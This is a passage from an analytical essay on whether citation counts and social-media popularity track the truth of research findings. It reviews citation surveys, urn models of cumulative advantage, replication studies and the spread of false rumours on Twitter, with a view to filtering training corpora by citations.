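Averaging over many citations removes only the biases that differ from one author to the next. Many citation analysts accept that individual authors cite for all sorts of reasons but argue that the irregularities disappear in large numbers. Small, for example, defended references as an indicator of influence "in the aggregate", even though no single reference list is a reliable record. Averaging does reduce the effect of authors favouring a former supervisor or a friend, because those citations are spread thinly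 over many papers. But if most authors prefer surprising results, that preference will remain however many references are counted.

### References added for advantage

Authors sometimes choose references for advantage, such as to please a reviewer or a powerful colleague, rather than to credit earlier work or support an argument. This is called strategic citation, and its best-known form is coercion by journal editors. In *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing* (2012), Wilhite and Fong asked researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business whether an editor had told them to add references to the editor's own journal without identifying anything the manuscript had failed to acknowledge. About one in five respondents said yes.

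Editors coerce citations to raise their journal's impact factor, so coercion can distort the ranking of journals even if it adds little to any one paper's citation count. A filter applied to whole journals, like the one used for *Galactica*, is therefore more vulnerable to coercion than one applied to individual papers.

Reviewers can ask for references too. Hoppe, Arabi and Hutchins (2023) found that researchers insert 11.6 per cent of the references in their biomedical papers during peer review, and that these late additions are more likely to go to less-cited papers. Many presumably fix real oversights. Whatever the motive, they don't seem to explain why the most famous papers are cited so much more than the rest.

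### Asking authors about their own references

*How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers about their own references, whereas outsiders who classify references have to guess from the text why a paper was cited. In 2018 the team emailed 63,049 people who had published papers in 2015 and asked each about two particular references in one of those papers. They received answers about 17,154 references from 9,380 authors in 15 fields, from oncology to linguistics.

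The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the author's paper. Answers ran from 1, for almost no influence, to 5, for a reference that motivated the entire project. After excluding self-citations, the researchers found that 54 per cent of references scored 1 or 2. A typical reference at level 2 had led to about a sentence in the discussion. Only 17.6 per cent scored 4 or 5, which the researchers counted as major influence.

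By this measure, more than half of the references were rhetorical, meaning that authors added them to support or decorate an argument although the cited work had hardly influenced them. The share in the literature as a whole may be lower, because Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled evenly from every percentile of the citation ranking. Heavily cited papers receive a disproportionate share of all citations, and references to those papers were more influential.

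In the survey, the estimated probability that a reference had major influence rose with the cited paper's citation count, from 6.2 per cent for a paper with one citation to 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. These estimates hold the author's expertise and some other factors fixed, which is why most of them fall below the overall figure of 17.6 per cent. Critics of citation counts had not expected this pattern, and several had complained that famous papers attract empty references. Star, for instance, thought that people who cited her classic paper on "boundary objects" tended to miss key features of the concept.

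References with little influence are therefore only loosely concentrated among lightly cited papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues say that, in many fields, citations to papers with 0 to 100 citations represent broadly similar influence, and that this range probably includes the vast majority of papers. "Broadly similar" seems generous, since the coefficients of their overall model imply a probability of about 12 per cent at 100 citations, nearly double the probability at one citation. Either way, the very top of the ranking doesn't consist mainly of papers that people cite for show. A filter that selected those papers would select work that had changed what other specialists did, but that work wouldn't necessarily be correct.

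### Showing and hiding the count

The survey also included an experiment. A random 15 per cent of forms showed how many citations the reference had and where this placed it among papers from the same field and year. The other forms left this out. Authors then rated the reference on a percentile scale, where 50 meant a typical paper in the field.

Showing raters the citation count lowered their average ratings of papers in the less-cited half by 2.9 points for overall quality, 3.6 for significance, 3.7 for novelty and 4.9 for generalisability. It made no substantial difference for papers in the more-cited half. The effects are small, but the raters had already chosen to cite these papers, and many probably knew roughly how well known they were. Someone reading a paper for the first time may rely more on the count.

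The rating for validity, the rated quality closest to truth, fell by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that researchers may judge validity by fixed methodological standards, which would make their opinion of it harder to sway. Or researchers may think citation counts don't indicate validity, which would suggest that being valid doesn't raise a paper's citations much.

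The ratings on forms without citation counts fit the second interpretation slightly better. On those forms, authors rated the more-cited half 4.7 points above the less-cited half for overall quality, but only 3.1 points above it for validity, the smallest gap of the five qualities. These ratings are still opinions, and repeating the work would be a better test of whether heavily cited findings are true.

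### One project, three readings

Earlier versions of this study reached different conclusions. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong*, an abstract, reported preliminary findings that authors knew the contents of famous references less well than those of obscure ones, that highly cited and rarely cited works had equal influence per citation, and that status signals entirely explained why well-cited papers seemed better. It concluded that the evidence supported the constructivist theory.

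By 2020 the first two findings had reversed. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) reported that citing authors knew highly cited papers better and were influenced more by them. The researchers attributed much of this to a "double status effect", in which status brings a paper more citations and makes each citation more meaningful. Citing authors discovered famous papers earlier in a project and more often through colleagues or talks, so they had time to read them and change their plans. References discovered during peer review received the lowest quality ratings.

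The 2022 article analyses the same 17,154 references but puts less weight on status, suggesting that "differences in underlying quality remain key". The experiment can't settle this. The modest effect of displaying counts suggests that status is only part of the explanation. But when counts were hidden, the two halves of the ranking differed in perceived quality by less than five percentile points, which looks small beside the difference in their citation counts.

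The later papers may have reached the opposite result from the preliminary abstract because their models compare references chosen by the same author and adjust for that author's expertise. Famous papers probably attract more citations from neighbouring fields, where people know them only slightly, so an unadjusted comparison could make them look poorly read.

### How rhetorical citing could help

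In an agent-based model, which simulates the choices of many individual actors, citation counts are a worse guide to quality without the many references that reflect little influence. The model contains 600 papers of differing quality. One thousand simulated researchers arrive one at a time, and each follows the same steps to compile a list of 40 references.

1. The researcher estimates the quality of every paper. The estimate depends on the paper's actual quality, its fit with the researcher's interests, its citations so far and a random error.
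2. The researcher reads the 120 papers with the highest estimates. Reading removes the error and the influence of citations.
3. The researcher cites the papers whose quality, adjusted for fit, exceeds a personal threshold. These are substantive citations.
4. If the list still has room, the researcher fills it with the papers of greatest rhetorical value. This value depends on how well a paper supports the researcher's own claims and on how good it appears to be.

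The model's builders compared this version with two that contain only substantive citations. In one, researchers leave the remaining places in their reference lists empty, and in the other they fill them with the next-best papers. Allowing rhetorical citations raised the correlation between quality and citations by about 2.5 per cent and reduced the inequality of citation counts by about 30 per cent.

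This happens because researchers who cite only on quality tend to choose the same few papers. In the versions without rhetorical citing, the papers ranked 41st to 150th in quality received only about 18 per cent of citations, and those below them received very few, so a good paper could have almost as few citations as a bad one. Rhetorical citing moved citations from the best papers to the merely good ones, while bad papers still received hardly any. Citation counts therefore reflected differences in quality across a wider range of papers.

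The correlation improves by only about 0.02, and that figure depends on the model's definition of rhetorical value. A paper that takes one side of a debate is useful to researchers on that side and useless to their opponents, so their preferences partly cancel out. A vivid style or an appealing conclusion might attract nearly everyone, in which case preferences would not cancel out. R in the equation is closer to this shared appeal. The model also assumes that nobody writes papers differently to collect citations.

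A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily help a filter that keeps only the most-cited papers. The versions without rhetorical citing concentrate citations on the best papers, which are the ones a strict filter is supposed to find.

### Two equal papers and an urn

Large differences in citations can arise without any difference in content. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew largely on interviews with Nobel laureates, who said that famous scientists receive too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little.

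Merton's 1988 article adds the case of the biologists Lewontin and Hubby, who published two joint papers back to back in one issue of a journal. The paper with Lewontin's name first collected about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's name first about 310. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was already well known to the population geneticists who read the journal. But the papers also differed in content. Hubby's described a method and Lewontin's the results of applying it, and geneticists may have had more use for the results.

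In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price set out the mathematics, starting from an urn scheme that he credits to Pólya. The urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Each colour stands for a paper, and the two papers are equally good and have one citation each. To assign the next citation, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. A paper's chance of getting the next citation is therefore proportional to the number it already has.

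The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The probability of drawing two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of two blacks is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the red–black totals 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3 are therefore equally likely.

The same holds however long the process runs. After 98 draws, the papers have 100 citations between them, and the red paper is equally likely to have any total from 1 to 99. One paper has at least three times as many citations as the other if red has 25 or fewer, or 75 or more. This happens in 50 of the 99 possible outcomes, or about half the time. In 20 of the 99, one paper has at least nine times as many as the other. If each new citation were equally likely to go to either paper regardless of the counts, a gap of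 at least threefold would appear less than once in a million trials.

Price thought Pólya's urn scheme had to be changed before it could describe citations. In Pólya's version, every black draw makes red less likely next time. But when a paper isn't cited, nothing has happened that could count against it. Price therefore considered an urn in which a red draw adds a red ball and a black draw adds nothing.

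In his simplest illustration, each paper has its own urn, which starts with one red and one black ball, and draws continue until the first black. Half of the urns fail on the first draw. Two thirds of the rest succeed a second time, three quarters of those succeed a third time, and so on, so the share with at least n successes is 1/(n + 1). Among 1,000 identical papers, about 500 would end with no citations and about 10 with 99 or more. Real citation counts are distributed similarly, with many papers near zero and a long tail of very high counts.

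One reason heavily cited papers might attract more citations is that authors copy references from each other. If an author picks a reference at random from the lists in other papers, the chance of picking a particular work is proportional to the number of lists that contain it. Copying seems to be common. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003), cited by Nicolaisen, traced misprints in references and found that almost 80 per cent were repetitions.

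Real papers differ in quality, but early luck can offset a sizeable difference. Suppose readers find the red paper twice as attractive, so each red ball counts double in the draw. With one ball of each colour, red has a 2/3 chance of getting the next citation, and if it does, its chance of getting the one after that rises to 4/5. But if black gets the first citation, its two balls count the same as the single red one, and the chances become even.

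### Prizes and songs

Unequal citation counts don't prove that recognition attracts more recognition, because better papers would also be cited more. To separate the two effects, researchers need a change in recognition that leaves the papers themselves unchanged. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) used appointments by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, as such a change. They matched papers that scientists had published before becoming Hughes investigators with similar papers by other scientists. The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* quotes Azoulay as saying that the matched papers had indistinguishable citation histories before the award.

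Papers already in print gained citations after the appointment, although it could not have improved them. *How the 'Matthew Effect' helps some scientific papers gain popularity* (2015), a news account of the study, reports an overall increase of 12 per cent. The increase was nearly twice as large for papers in lower-profile journals, while papers in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science* gained little. Azoulay and colleagues describe the effect as small and brief, but larger when an article's quality was uncertain.

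An increase of 12 per cent is much smaller than the gaps the urn produces. But the appointment was a single event that usually came after a paper had begun to build its reputation, while the urn compounds every advantage from the first citation. Part of the increase may also have been reasonable, since a reader unsure about a paper could treat the institute's choice of its author as evidence that the work was sound.

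Nobody can rerun the history of a scientific field to see whether the same papers come out on top. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did the equivalent for music in an experiment published in 2006. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight groups, where they could see how many times earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song. The download counts in every group started at zero.

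Visible counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs, and different songs became hits in different groups. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one group and 40th in another. Success was only partly chance, since the songs those visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

Songs make no checkable claims, so "best" here means most appealing to people who choose for themselves. A text's appeal would combine truth and persuasiveness. The experiment therefore measured how far early luck can obscure the two together, not whether it obscures one more than the other. People also herd this way when voting online, where the text they vote on may well contain claims.

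### What a head start does to truth

An early lead that comes from luck is part of E. Suppose feedback raises luck's share of the variation in popularity from 55 per cent, as in the earlier example, to 80 per cent, and persuasiveness still counts twice as much as truth. The weight on truth then falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the weight on persuasiveness from 0.6 to 0.4. As a result, a filter that keeps the most popular tenth raises mean truth by 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.53, and mean persuasiveness by 0.70 instead of 1.05.

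Both gains shrink by a third, because chance weakens the effects of truth and persuasiveness alike. Evidence that luck strongly affects citation counts is therefore good reason to think that citations are a weak sign of truth, but not that they favour persuasive papers over true ones.

This holds only if the head start has nothing to do with the paper's content. If the first readers cite a paper for its catchy title, the later citations that follow from theirs extend the title's advantage, so the effect belongs in b, not c. If the first readers check the methods and cite the paper because it is sound, the same feedback increases a. A famous author's head start could increase a or b, because the author may have become famous partly through care, a gift for presentation or both.

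The first readers therefore matter a lot, and the first people to cite a paper can usually judge it better than the first people to vote on a Reddit link can judge the link.

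## Are highly cited papers more likely to be true?

If the people who cite papers are good judges of them, sound findings should collect more citations than mistaken ones. Researchers test this by comparing the citation counts of findings that held up when other teams tried to repeat them with the counts of findings that didn't. Most of these comparisons come from psychology and neighbouring fields. They provide little evidence that true findings are cited more, and not much more evidence that false ones are.

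### What a replication can show

A finding replicates if a new study of the same question, with new data, finds it again. Replication is the closest thing to a test of truth that researchers have applied to large numbers of papers, but it can miss true findings and confirm false ones.

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, which is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. An effect is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

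Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria for successful replication, and the share of papers that succeeded ranged from 29 to 75 per cent depending on the criterion. The most lenient criterion pools the old data with the new, so the original result counts as evidence for itself. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a paper can fail because the new effect is larger than the old one.

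A true finding can fail to replicate through bad luck, or because the new study differs from the old one in some way that matters. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama again or the current president, and the choice depends on what the original claim was about. Replicators also make mistakes. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* argues that several failures in a 2015 project to repeat 100 psychology studies were invalid because of problems in the new data, and that the project's records were never updated to show this. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the SCORE results and found that one original study and one replication, at their typical sizes, often contain too little information for a firm verdict by any method.

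A false conclusion can pass a replication test because both studies may share a flaw. If a survey finds that people who own more books live longer, a second survey will probably find the same, since richer people tend to have both more books and better health. Neither survey would show that books lengthen life.

If these errors are equally common for highly cited and rarely cited papers, they make true and false findings harder to tell apart and push any correlation with citations towards zero. A study that finds no relation between citations and replication is therefore weaker evidence against a link between citations and truth than it seems.

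### A gap of 153 citations

The best-known result comes from *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021), which examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and social-science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. Half of the papers had failed to replicate. By the end of 2019, those papers had on average 153 more citations than the ones that replicated, or about 16 more a year. For scale, the average paper in those psychology journals received 3 to 6 citations a year, and the average paper in *Nature* or *Science* about 40.

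Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data imply that papers that failed to replicate had roughly twice as many citations as those that replicated. The data contain 20,252 citing papers, or about 253 for each of the 80 papers, and the gap between failures and successes was 153 citations. UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, announced instead that papers that fail to replicate "are cited 153 times more", which most readers would take as a ratio. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had invited the mistake by writing "cited 153 times less" for a difference in counts. The release also turned a gap of 300 citations in *Nature* and *Science* into "300 times more", and the trade magazine Lab Manager repeated its "16 times more per year".

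A twofold gap would still be a problem for anyone who selects papers by citations. But it rests on a yes-or-no verdict, which can turn on whether a replication just reaches or just misses significance. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also tried a graded measure, the size of the effect in the replication divided by its size in the original. Moving from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the full original effect) was associated with 85 fewer citations (P = 0.057). Dismissing this result because it misses the 0.05 cutoff would repeat the problem with the yes-or-no verdict. Still, the gap on the graded measure is not much more than half as large, and it is less certain.

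The sample is also small, and a few famous papers can dominate an average of citation counts. The estimated gap was largest in *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result held up well across 36 versions of their analysis, but all 36 used the same papers.

The study also doesn't show why the gap exists. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but acknowledge that they couldn't test this. If they are right, selection by journals creates the correlation, in the way McElreath described, and it need not exist among all submitted manuscripts. The gap could also arise without lenient reviewers, because surprising results attract attention and, being unlikely to begin with, are more often flukes. In that case, interesting results would be less reliable among rejected manuscripts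 too.

A corpus builder who filters published papers doesn't need to know which explanation is correct, because journals have already selected those papers. The answer matters more for the broader claim that people prefer exciting falsehoods to dull truths. Only the second explanation supports that claim, and it requires evidence about papers that journals rejected.

### Larger samples

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) examined 190 replications of papers from 27 journals, most of them in psychology. Eighty (42 per cent) had succeeded. In a statistical model that also included the journal's impact factor and the number of authors, more-cited papers were slightly more likely to replicate, but the margin of error just included zero. Dougherty and Horne concluded that the data strongly favoured no relation, by 13 to 1.

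That conclusion seems too firm. These odds depend on how large an effect the researchers thought possible beforehand, so they can favour "no effect" while the data still allow a useful one. A filter based on citations also doesn't hold impact factor fixed, so the relevant analysis is the one in which Dougherty and Horne left out the other measures. If they used natural logarithms, the estimates from that analysis imply that a paper with ten times the usual number of citations has about a 46 per cent chance of replicating, with a margin of error from about 34 to 58 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a typical paper. So the study rules out a strong relationship between citations and replicability in either direction, but there could still be a weak one.

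These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that papers that fail to replicate get twice as many citations. About half of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's papers came from the 2015 psychology project, and when Dougherty and Horne analysed all 100 studies from that project, citations didn't predict whether a study would replicate. Neither did the first author's citations or the prestige of the author's university. The best predictor they tried was how surprising the original finding had seemed to the replicators. Surprising findings failed more often, but even this evidence was inconclusive. That pattern fits the explanation based on flukes slightly better than the one based on lenient reviewers.

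Dougherty and Horne also checked 45,144 articles in psychology and neuroscience for careless work, using statcheck, a program that recalculates a paper's P values from the other numbers the authors report. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as significant. These errors tended to favour the results authors would like to find. Authors wrongly reported 4.8 per cent of non-significant results as significant, but only 0.3 per cent of significant ones as non-significant.

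Articles with such an error averaged 52 citations, and those without averaged 47. But articles that report more tests have more chances to contain an error, and the relation between errors and citations disappeared once Dougherty and Horne controlled for the number of tests, the year and the area of psychology. Citation counts were also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Across some 300,000 significant results, the data in papers with 10 citations were only marginally stronger than in papers with more than 1,000.

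The error rate fell from about 4 per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors to a little under 2 in those with the highest, and almost all of the fall occurred between impact factors of 0 and 2. But journals with higher impact factors also published slightly weaker evidence, and their findings seemed if anything less likely to replicate. A rule like *Galactica*'s, which dropped journals with an impact factor below 1, might therefore remove some of the most careless reporting without making the remaining findings more replicable. *Galactica* excluded psychology altogether, so its builders would have benefited only if the pattern holds in other fields.

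### Estimating replicability from wording

Replications are expensive, and a few hundred of them can't show much about a whole discipline. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) tried to get around this with machine learning. They trained a model on the texts of papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, then used it to estimate how likely each of 14,126 other papers was to replicate. These were nearly all the papers that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years.

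A paper's own citation count had no relation to its estimated replicability, but papers by people with more publications and citations over their careers scored higher. One possible reason is that a career total averages over many papers, so luck with any single paper matters less. Papers that drew more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate.

All three results concern the model's estimates, and its training data included no replications of most of these papers. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model from the original data and parts of the code. They found 37 duplicates and 3 papers with contradictory labels among the 388 training entries. Their first reconstruction classified 63 per cent of papers correctly, compared with the 68 per cent Wu and colleagues reported. After they removed the faulty entries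 and adjusted the model, it reached 70 per cent, so its modest success doesn't depend on the duplicates.

More seriously, the model responds to style. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos compared its scores with 220 features of language, such as the number of nouns. Seventy-five correlated with the scores, when about 11 would be expected to by chance. Five still correlated under a stricter test, including the number of named entities (such as people, places and organisations). Papers with more named entities scored lower, with a correlation of −0.45.

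Style could be a legitimate clue, because researchers with weak results may write differently from those with strong ones. But the model's use of style undermines the finding about media attention. Journalists may prefer papers with a certain style, and if the model gives that style lower scores, media attention and low scores will go together whether or not the papers' findings are false. The finding about citations has a different weakness, because the model misclassifies nearly a third of papers and that much noise could hide a weak relation. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that a later set of automated systems, from SCORE, imitated human judgements to a modest degree but couldn't distinguish replicable claims from non-replicable ones.

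Biomedical research provides evidence about news coverage without relying on such a model. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies covered by newspapers with later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Just under half agreed with the meta-analysis. Only 34 per cent of the studies that were first to report a finding agreed, compared with 56 per cent of follow-up studies. If later authors credit a finding to whoever reported it first, as they often do, citations will also tend to go to the kind of study that is less likely to hold up.

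### What happens after a failure

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no sign that citations become a better guide to truth after other researchers have tested a paper. The citation gap between papers that failed to replicate and those that replicated didn't change significantly once the replications were public, and only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. The share was 15 per cent for *Nature* and *Science*, 12 per cent for psychology and 9 per cent for economics. However, they could follow the papers for only a few years after the replications, and for only about one year for *Nature* and *Science*.

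Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, took 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14 per cent below the predicted 24.1, and the shortfall grew over time.

Clark and colleagues compared failed papers only with their own past, so differences between failed and successful papers can't explain the result. Other criticism of the failed papers could explain it, because such criticism often appears at about the same time as the failed replication. Some of the remaining citations are critical, so approving citations probably fell by more than 14 per cent.

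Even if the failed replications caused the whole decline, it would barely affect a citation filter, because such filters normally use a paper's total citations, which never go down. For example, suppose a paper gets 24 citations a year for ten years, then fails to replicate and gets 21 a year for the next five. It ends up with 345 citations instead of the 360 it would have had without the failure. A filter with a threshold of 200 would keep the paper in either case.

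### How a weak claim can look established

Averages over many papers don't show how selective citing can affect a single claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one such case, a claim about the muscle-wasting disease inclusion body myositis. The claim is that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres.

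Greenberg mapped all 242 papers he could find that addressed the claim, and the 675 citations among them. Of the early papers that reported data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

That is an average of about 50 citations per supportive paper and about 2 per critical paper. A filter that counted only citations on this question, with a threshold of 10, would very likely keep the evidence for the claim and discard the evidence against it.

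Greenberg called this preference citation bias, and described two other processes that strengthened the claim, which he called amplification and invention. In amplification, reviews and other papers without data of their own cited the supportive studies, and later authors cited those papers in turn. The number of chains of citations supporting the claim grew to more than 220,000, although the data at the end of them came from a handful of studies. In invention, authors cited a hypothesis from an earlier paper as if it were an established fact.

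None of this required anyone to prefer false claims. An author who needs a reference for a background sentence will naturally choose one that agrees with it, and will often find it in another paper's reference list. Each citation then makes further citations more likely, as in Price's urn model. Greenberg studied one belief about one disease, so his work shows how selective citing can make a weak claim look established, but not how often this happens.

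### Medicine's most-cited trials

Clinical medicine provides the most encouraging figures. In *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024) identified 89 medical studies that tested a treatment or means of prevention and had more than 2,000 citations. For 24 of them, they found a later study or meta-analysis large and rigorous enough to serve as a replication, and 20 of the 24 replicated. The effects in the replications were also about as large as in the originals, whereas in SCORE they were less than half as large.

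John Ioannidis's 2005 survey of highly cited clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 was less favourable. Later research had confirmed 44 per cent, contradicted 16 per cent, and found smaller effects than another 16 per cent had reported. The remaining 24 per cent had no adequate follow-up. Of the studies with adequate follow-up, about 58 per cent held up, compared with 83 per cent in the newer sample. The gap may partly reflect small samples and different methods, but clinical research has also changed. Many countries now require researchers to register a trial's plan before the trial begins, which makes it harder to hide an inconvenient result.

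The newer study has no comparison group of less cited trials, so it can't show whether highly cited trials are more likely to hold up. Of its 89 studies, 81 were randomised trials and 80 appeared in one journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Less cited trials of the same design might hold up just as well. Gonçalves da Costa and colleagues planned to check whether citations per year predicted success within their sample, but with only four failures they had little chance of detecting a difference. Ioannidis did compare his highly cited studies with matched studies that had fewer citations, and the share that later research refuted did not differ significantly between the two groups.

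### Are citations among SCORE's indicators?

SCORE also looked for quicker ways to tell which findings might be trustworthy, and *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, by Abatayo and colleagues, brings its results together. The researchers checked findings by replicating studies with new data, repeating the original analysis on the original data, and applying different but reasonable analyses to the original data. The correlations between the three kinds of check were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, although the way the researchers chose claims for testing probably distorted one of these. A paper that passes one check is therefore not much more likely to pass another, which limits what any single indicator could predict.

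Other possible indicators of credibility did even worse. Their correlations with the three checks ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 in size, with a median of 0.08. The abstract that reports these figures doesn't list the indicators, so the median may not apply to citation counts. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which announced SCORE's results, doesn't mention citation counts either. The centre concludes more generally that no single indicator of credibility exists.

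The figure can still illustrate how little a typical indicator could help a filter. Suppose that half of the papers in a pool replicate and that citations correlate with replication at 0.08. Keeping the most-cited tenth would then raise the share that replicates by 0.08 × 1.755 × 0.5, or about 7 percentage points, to 57 per cent. Here 1.755 is the mean popularity of the kept papers, as before, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a fifty-fifty outcome. If the correlation were −0.08, the share would fall to 43 per cent.

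### What a citation threshold would do to a corpus

In psychology, which has by far the most evidence, a citation threshold would probably change the share of replicable findings very little. The relation between citations and replicability is positive in some studies and negative in others, and it is near zero in the larger ones. The only evidence for economics is the 18 papers in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's sample, which suggest that a threshold would lower the share but are too few to establish it. The evidence for such a drop is strongest for social-science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*, though it comes from 21 papers. In clinical medicine, a very high threshold would keep mostly sound trials, but nobody has shown that a lower one would do worse. None of these studies covers physics, chemistry or computer science.

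Nearly all of this evidence concerns papers that well-regarded journals had already selected. The selection model predicts that this can hide part of a positive correlation. Citations may distinguish sound work from worthless work better across the entire literature, which includes journals that print almost anything for a fee, than among papers in *Psychological Science*.

Using the same citation threshold for every field would also change the mix of fields, because some fields cite far more than others. SCORE's replication rates suggest how much this might matter in the social sciences.

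| Field | Papers tested | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 63% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% |
| Business | 36 | 47% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% |

The differences between these fields are no larger than chance could produce, so shifting a corpus from one to another would have no predictable effect. The mix of journals could matter more. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, 62 per cent of the *Nature* and *Science* papers replicated, compared with 39 per cent of the psychology papers. A cutoff of 20 citations a year would keep many of the *Nature* and *Science* papers but few of the psychology papers. The share of replicable findings could therefore rise, even though the more cited papers within each group replicated less often.

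Replicability is also only part of a text's reliability, which covers every checkable claim. A psychology paper whose main effect fails to replicate may still describe its methods, data and earlier research correctly. A filter that changed the replication rate by 7 points would therefore probably change the reliability of the corpus by less.

A threshold on total citations introduces a more predictable bias in favour of old papers. Since a replication is always newer than the study it tests, a filtered corpus could for some years contain a famous finding without the paper that failed to reproduce it. Big replication projects escape this problem, since the report on the 100 psychology studies collected nearly 3,000 citations in three years. But as Clark and colleagues point out, such projects tend to play down which particular papers failed, so a corpus could report that most of the findings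 hadn't replicated without making clear which ones.

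## Do votes, shares and stars track accuracy?

Most people who cite a paper work in its field, but anyone with an account can upvote a link, share a post or star a software project. These users usually decide in seconds and lose nothing if they are wrong. They also have no editor or reviewer to please, so some of the pressures that distort citations don't apply to them. Reddit posts aren't replicated the way studies can be, so researchers have to judge the accuracy of popular posts by fact-checkers' verdicts or ratings of whole news outlets.

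### False rumours on Twitter

The best-known study of sharing, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced how rumours spread on Twitter (now X) between 2006 and 2017. It covered rumours that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The data contain about 126,000 cascades, each made up of one original tweet and all the retweets that descend from it, so a rumour that ten people post independently has ten cascades.

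Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false rumour than a true one, after adjustment for the posting account's follower count and other features. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The pattern was the same with and without automated accounts, so it reflects what people chose to share. In the earlier notation, a + bρ seems to have been negative for these cascades, which is when a popularity filter lowers average truth.

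Part of the reason may be that false rumours are newer to their readers. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours with tweets that about 5,000 users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours differed more from those tweets than the true ones did. Replies to false rumours expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more trust. Some people presumably shared false rumours they didn't believe, so a retweet is good evidence that a post caught someone's attention but weaker evidence that it persuaded them.

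Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false rumours travelled through longer chains of people and spread more widely at each step. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. When they compared true and false cascades of the same size, nearly all of these differences vanished. False cascades had looked deeper and broader because they were larger. Stanford News (2021) reports the researchers' conclusion that false news is simply more infectious, for reasons that are still unclear. The correction matters for recognising false news by the shape of its spread, but a popularity filter uses only the count, which was higher for the false cascades.

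A modest difference in how often each post is reshared can produce a large difference in the total number of posts. Suppose that each post of a true story is reshared 0.5 times on average. The average cascade then contains 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 posts. If each post of a false story is reshared 70 per cent more often, or 0.85 times, the average cascade contains 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 posts, more than three times as many.

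### Rumours and ordinary news

Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, not routine news such as a parliament passing its budget, so the true stories in the Twitter study are ones that sounded as if they might be false. Vosoughi and colleagues partly addressed this with a second sample, in which three students checked 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection algorithm had selected those cascades, so the second sample also leaves out most ordinary news.

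A corpus builder who counts shares would probably add up every share of a page, whoever posted it first, whereas Vosoughi and colleagues measured single cascades. They also report that true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 separate cascades. A true story that thousands of people post independently can collect more shares in total than a false one that spreads through a single long chain. In a note, they discuss an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours received more shares each. They consider that result inconclusive because the sample was smaller and predated the rise of false news after 2013.

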